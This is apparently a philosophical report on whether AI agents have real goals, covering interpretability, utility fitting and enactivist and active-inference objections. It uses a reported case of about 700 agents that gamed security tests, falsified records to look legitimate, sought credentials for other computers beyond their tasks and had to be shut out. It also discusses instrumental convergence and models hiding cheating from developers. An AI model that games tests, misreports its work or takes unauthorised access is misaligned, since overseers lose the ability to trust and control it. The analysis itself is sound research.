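In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers look for a system's attitudes in its internal workings as well as its behaviour. An attitude here is a state such as believing or wanting, directed at a proposition such as "the scorer reads the record". His ideal is a "thought logger" that lists a system's most important attitudes as they change. For one of the agents, it might list a strong belief that the scorer reads the record and a desire that the scorer pass this run.

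Existing methods are far from being able to identify an agent's beliefs and desires. A probe might detect information about a strict scorer in an agent's activity, but that information could be there whether the agent believes the scorer is strict, doubts it, or imagines it for the sake of argument. To identify a desire, researchers have to know how the rest of the system uses the internal state. If they weakened the belief that the scorer is strict, the agent should submit the string and still try to pass. If they weakened the desire to pass, the agent should lose interest in the string but still describe the scorer as strict.

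No one has reported such an experiment on the Hugging Face agents, and the grid-world study of GPT-OSS-20B did not find a separate state for the goal even in a much simpler task. Chalmers's proposal is therefore a guide to what evidence to look for. It would also help when two explanations fit the same behaviour equally well, which is a problem for interpretationism, because the explanations can imply different things about the system's internal workings.

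### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in "Utility Engineering", claimed that large language models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then gave every outcome a utility that varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The chance that a model prefers A to B is then

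P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability.

Suppose A has an average utility of 2, B of 1 and C of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 92 per cent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 99.8 per cent of the time. No set of averages can fit a model that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula could therefore have failed to fit the larger models, but it fitted them well.

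The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika's team could also predict utilities from the models' internal activity. This shows that the activity contained information about the utilities, but not that the models used that information to choose.

Other researchers have found such preferences less stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that trivial changes to the format of a question could change the cultural values a model seemed to hold. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what models said they preferred to talk about with the topics they chose while moving through a virtual environment. The stated preferences often matched the choices, but more in some models than in others. The models' answers to a welfare questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts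 slightly.

Averaging can hide this kind of instability. Suppose a model always picks the option listed first. If an experimenter asks each question in both orders and averages the answers, the model appears indifferent between all outcomes. That is a consistent set of preferences, but the model has responded only to the order of the options.

People's choices also depend on the wording of a question, so instability alone does not show that a model has no preferences. But a preference for an outcome should at least survive changes to the question that leave the outcome the same. Even a stable preference on a questionnaire is weaker evidence for a goal than the rat's lever pressing, because the model only has to name an option, not act to bring it about. *On Goal-Models* suggests thinking of goals instead as models of how an agent wants the world to be, much like its model of how the world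 is. On that view, a system could have goals even if its preferences did not fit a consistent list of utilities, though the post describes the idea as still unformed and does not offer a test to replace the list.

### Whose standards of success?

Enactivists deny that language models have goals of their own, however consistent their choices are. Xabier Barandiaran, who helped formulate the three conditions for agency discussed earlier, applied them to language models with Lola Almendros. They concluded that a model fails the individuality condition because its activity neither produces the model nor directly affects it. It also fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and partly fails the asymmetry condition because it is not the lasting source of its interactions.

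The Hugging Face agents do better on asymmetry than a chatbot that waits for a question. They opened new channels of communication, gained access to other computers and kept going for days, which changed how they interacted with their surroundings. They still fail the condition of individuality. Some agents' experiments crashed the machines they were running on, but this did not damage the underlying model, and OpenAI could start more agents from it.

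An enactivist might find the message board more interesting than any single agent. Each message attracted agents that posted more messages, so the activity sustained itself somewhat as a smoker's habit does. But OpenAI had to launch the agents and supply the computers, and the activity shrank quickly after many agents stopped at once.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its standards of success come from itself. In their view, neither is true of language models, which learn by imitating human text and rely on external signals to evaluate what they produce. They think reinforcement learning comes closer to the enactive ideal because the system learns from the results of its own actions, but that it still lacks important elements.

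Their first answer does not fit current agents well. The Hugging Face agents tested their methods, noticed when a test had gone wrong and apologised to the others for false alarms. They relied on external signals to do this, but a mouse does too when it tastes the water to check whether it has reached the right spout.

The second answer is more plausible, because people wrote the tasks and designed the training. But the agents did not simply adopt the standard people gave them. They were instructed to use one particular flaw, and they tried to pass while only appearing to have used it. Training that rewarded high scores could have made them prefer passing to doing the task as instructed, but the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose. If training was the cause, the preference resulted from people's choices even though they did not want it, and it would remain when nobody was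 asking for it. A goal like that can be called the agent's own in one ordinary sense, although the agent's survival does not depend on it.

### Does learning from text rule out meaning?

Supporters of active inference have a related objection. In "Generating meaning" (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston, Andy Clark and others argue that animals understand the world because they have to control what happens to them. An animal's model has to predict the sensory results of its actions, and each action tests the model. A language model trained passively on text has never had to do this, so its words lack the same connection to the world. If they are right, a model that writes "I want to pass" may not understand what passing is.

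In an example Rafiee and Sutton borrow from Goddu and colleagues (2024), a system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that yellow comes after green. But if the light breaks, the system has no other knowledge to use, because it has learned the sequence without learning how anyone could change it.

The Hugging Face agents behaved differently when their predictions failed. Their machines sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents investigated the cause. They first attributed the restarts to a shortage of memory, then dropped this explanation when others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. One agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and was wrong. Another then set up a program to record each restart and help decide between the remaining explanations. Pezzulo and his colleagues consider this kind of active testing essential to understanding.

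They could answer that the agents had learned most of what they knew from text, and that their discoveries on the board did not change the underlying model. Both points are true of that week, but developers now also train models by having them act and rewarding the results, so "passive" describes only part of a model's training. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that language models were unusual active inference systems whose main deficiency was lacking a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. He discusses this view in the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). Running a model as an agent supplies much of that loop.

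The remaining objection is that an animal's actions keep it alive. This may affect whether anything is good or bad for the agent. But it is hard to see why it should affect whether the agent's phrase "the scorer" refers to the scorer, since an agent can find out that it is wrong about a scorer without being in danger.

### If goals are a fiction, is the danger one too?

In a Substack essay, Tim Scarfe, who hosts the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, calls goals an "anthropomorphic instrumental fiction", a device people use to make sense of behaviour. He argues that the case for existential risk from AI depends on taking this fiction literally. His opponent, Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, has warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

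Scarfe observes that people see goals everywhere, and that even infants interpret movements as aimed at something. Processes without goals can also look planned. Evolution has produced crab-like bodies several times from different ancestors, though it had no goal of doing so. He thinks the planning we attribute to an individual likewise takes place across a larger system that includes other agents and their shared surroundings.

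Scarfe then criticises two ideas associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system might have a trivial or terrible one. Instrumental convergence holds that many different goals would give a system similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Scarfe objects that both ideas treat a goal as a separate part that could be attached to any intelligence. In his view, goals and intelligence arise together from physical processes and are "likely to be entangled in an extremely complex fashion".

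Scarfe himself asks why so many researchers design their systems around goals if goals are a fiction. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) likewise describes the idea of an autonomous entity pursuing goals as pervasive in AI research. Popularity does not make the idea true, but it affects what people build. Developers who reward a system for reaching specified outcomes will tend to get one that reaches them reliably, even if "goal" is only a figure of speech.

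The main reply to Scarfe is that the danger depends on what a system reliably brings about. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out whether they wanted to pass, were role-playing as hackers or had no desires at all. Instrumental convergence does not require a realist reading of goals either. Access and resources make many outcomes more likely, so any system that tends to choose whatever makes an outcome more likely will tend to seek them. The agents looked for credentials for other companies' computers because these were useful, even though acquiring them was not part of their tasks.

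The same reply applies to the appeal to entanglement. The orthogonality thesis requires only that dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals be possible, not that developers can mix them freely. If capability and goals develop together in ways nobody understands, the result could be harmless, or it could be a capable system with a tendency its developers did not intend. Scarfe would have to show that entanglement favours harmless tendencies. Nor is it reassuring to call an AI's desire to harm us a fiction, since its desire to help us would be a fiction too.

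Scarfe's argument weakens one step in the case for existential risk. Some versions of that case assume that a system will pursue a single outcome consistently, even in situations unlike any in which people have observed it. If its behaviour comes from many local tendencies that happen to work together in familiar conditions, they might stop working together in unfamiliar ones. Most of the Hugging Face agents carried on, but a few held back for ethical reasons. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger. An agent with a single overriding goal would probably not vary so much. This variation is a reason to doubt predictions of relentless pursuit, but the 700 agents pursued an outcome consistently enough to do the damage.

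### What difference would realism make?

If the agents have an internal state that specifies passing the test as the outcome, we can predict that they will cheat in other tests too, including ones that have nothing to do with security. If they cheated because impossible security tasks and messages from other agents triggered particular habits, they might behave differently elsewhere. An instrumentalist can make either prediction but has to see how the agents behave in new situations before choosing between them, whereas a realist has a reason to look for the internal state first.

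The difference is greater when developers try to correct a system. Mazeika's team retrained a model so that its choices matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reported that its political bias fell, even in new scenarios. This result is encouraging and requires no view about inner goals. But developers who judge the result only by behaviour may be misled if the system is trying to influence what they see. The Hugging Face agents tried to make their records look legitimate, and about 7 per cent of the records that investigators studied contained false entries, though all the false entries they found were small tests. Training against visible cheating could remove the goal or teach the agents to hide it better, and the record of their actions might look the same in both cases. Developers would then need evidence from inside the model to know which had happened.

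The positions differ most on moral status. On some theories of well-being, a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have drawn on such theories to argue that some language agents may have well-being, because they have beliefs and desires. An interpretationist who accepts such a theory could reach this conclusion from behaviour alone. An enactivist will reject it on the grounds that nothing is at stake for the agent, and many others will say that well-being also requires conscious experience. Having an internal goal in this report's sense does not settle whether an agent has moral status, since a thermostat has such a goal and nobody thinks we wrong it by changing its setting.

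The agents' own words are not much help in deciding whether they have goals. Some wrote of "sacrifice" and "permadeath" when deciding whether to give up their tasks, but models learn such language from people, and giving up usually meant only a failed test. A reader of a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the name of the agent that refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it. Whatever we think of the agent, its refusal matters for prediction because it shows that the same conditions did not always lead to the same choice. To give the agent credit, we would also have to decide whether to credit that one run or the model, which joined the attack in hundreds of other runs.
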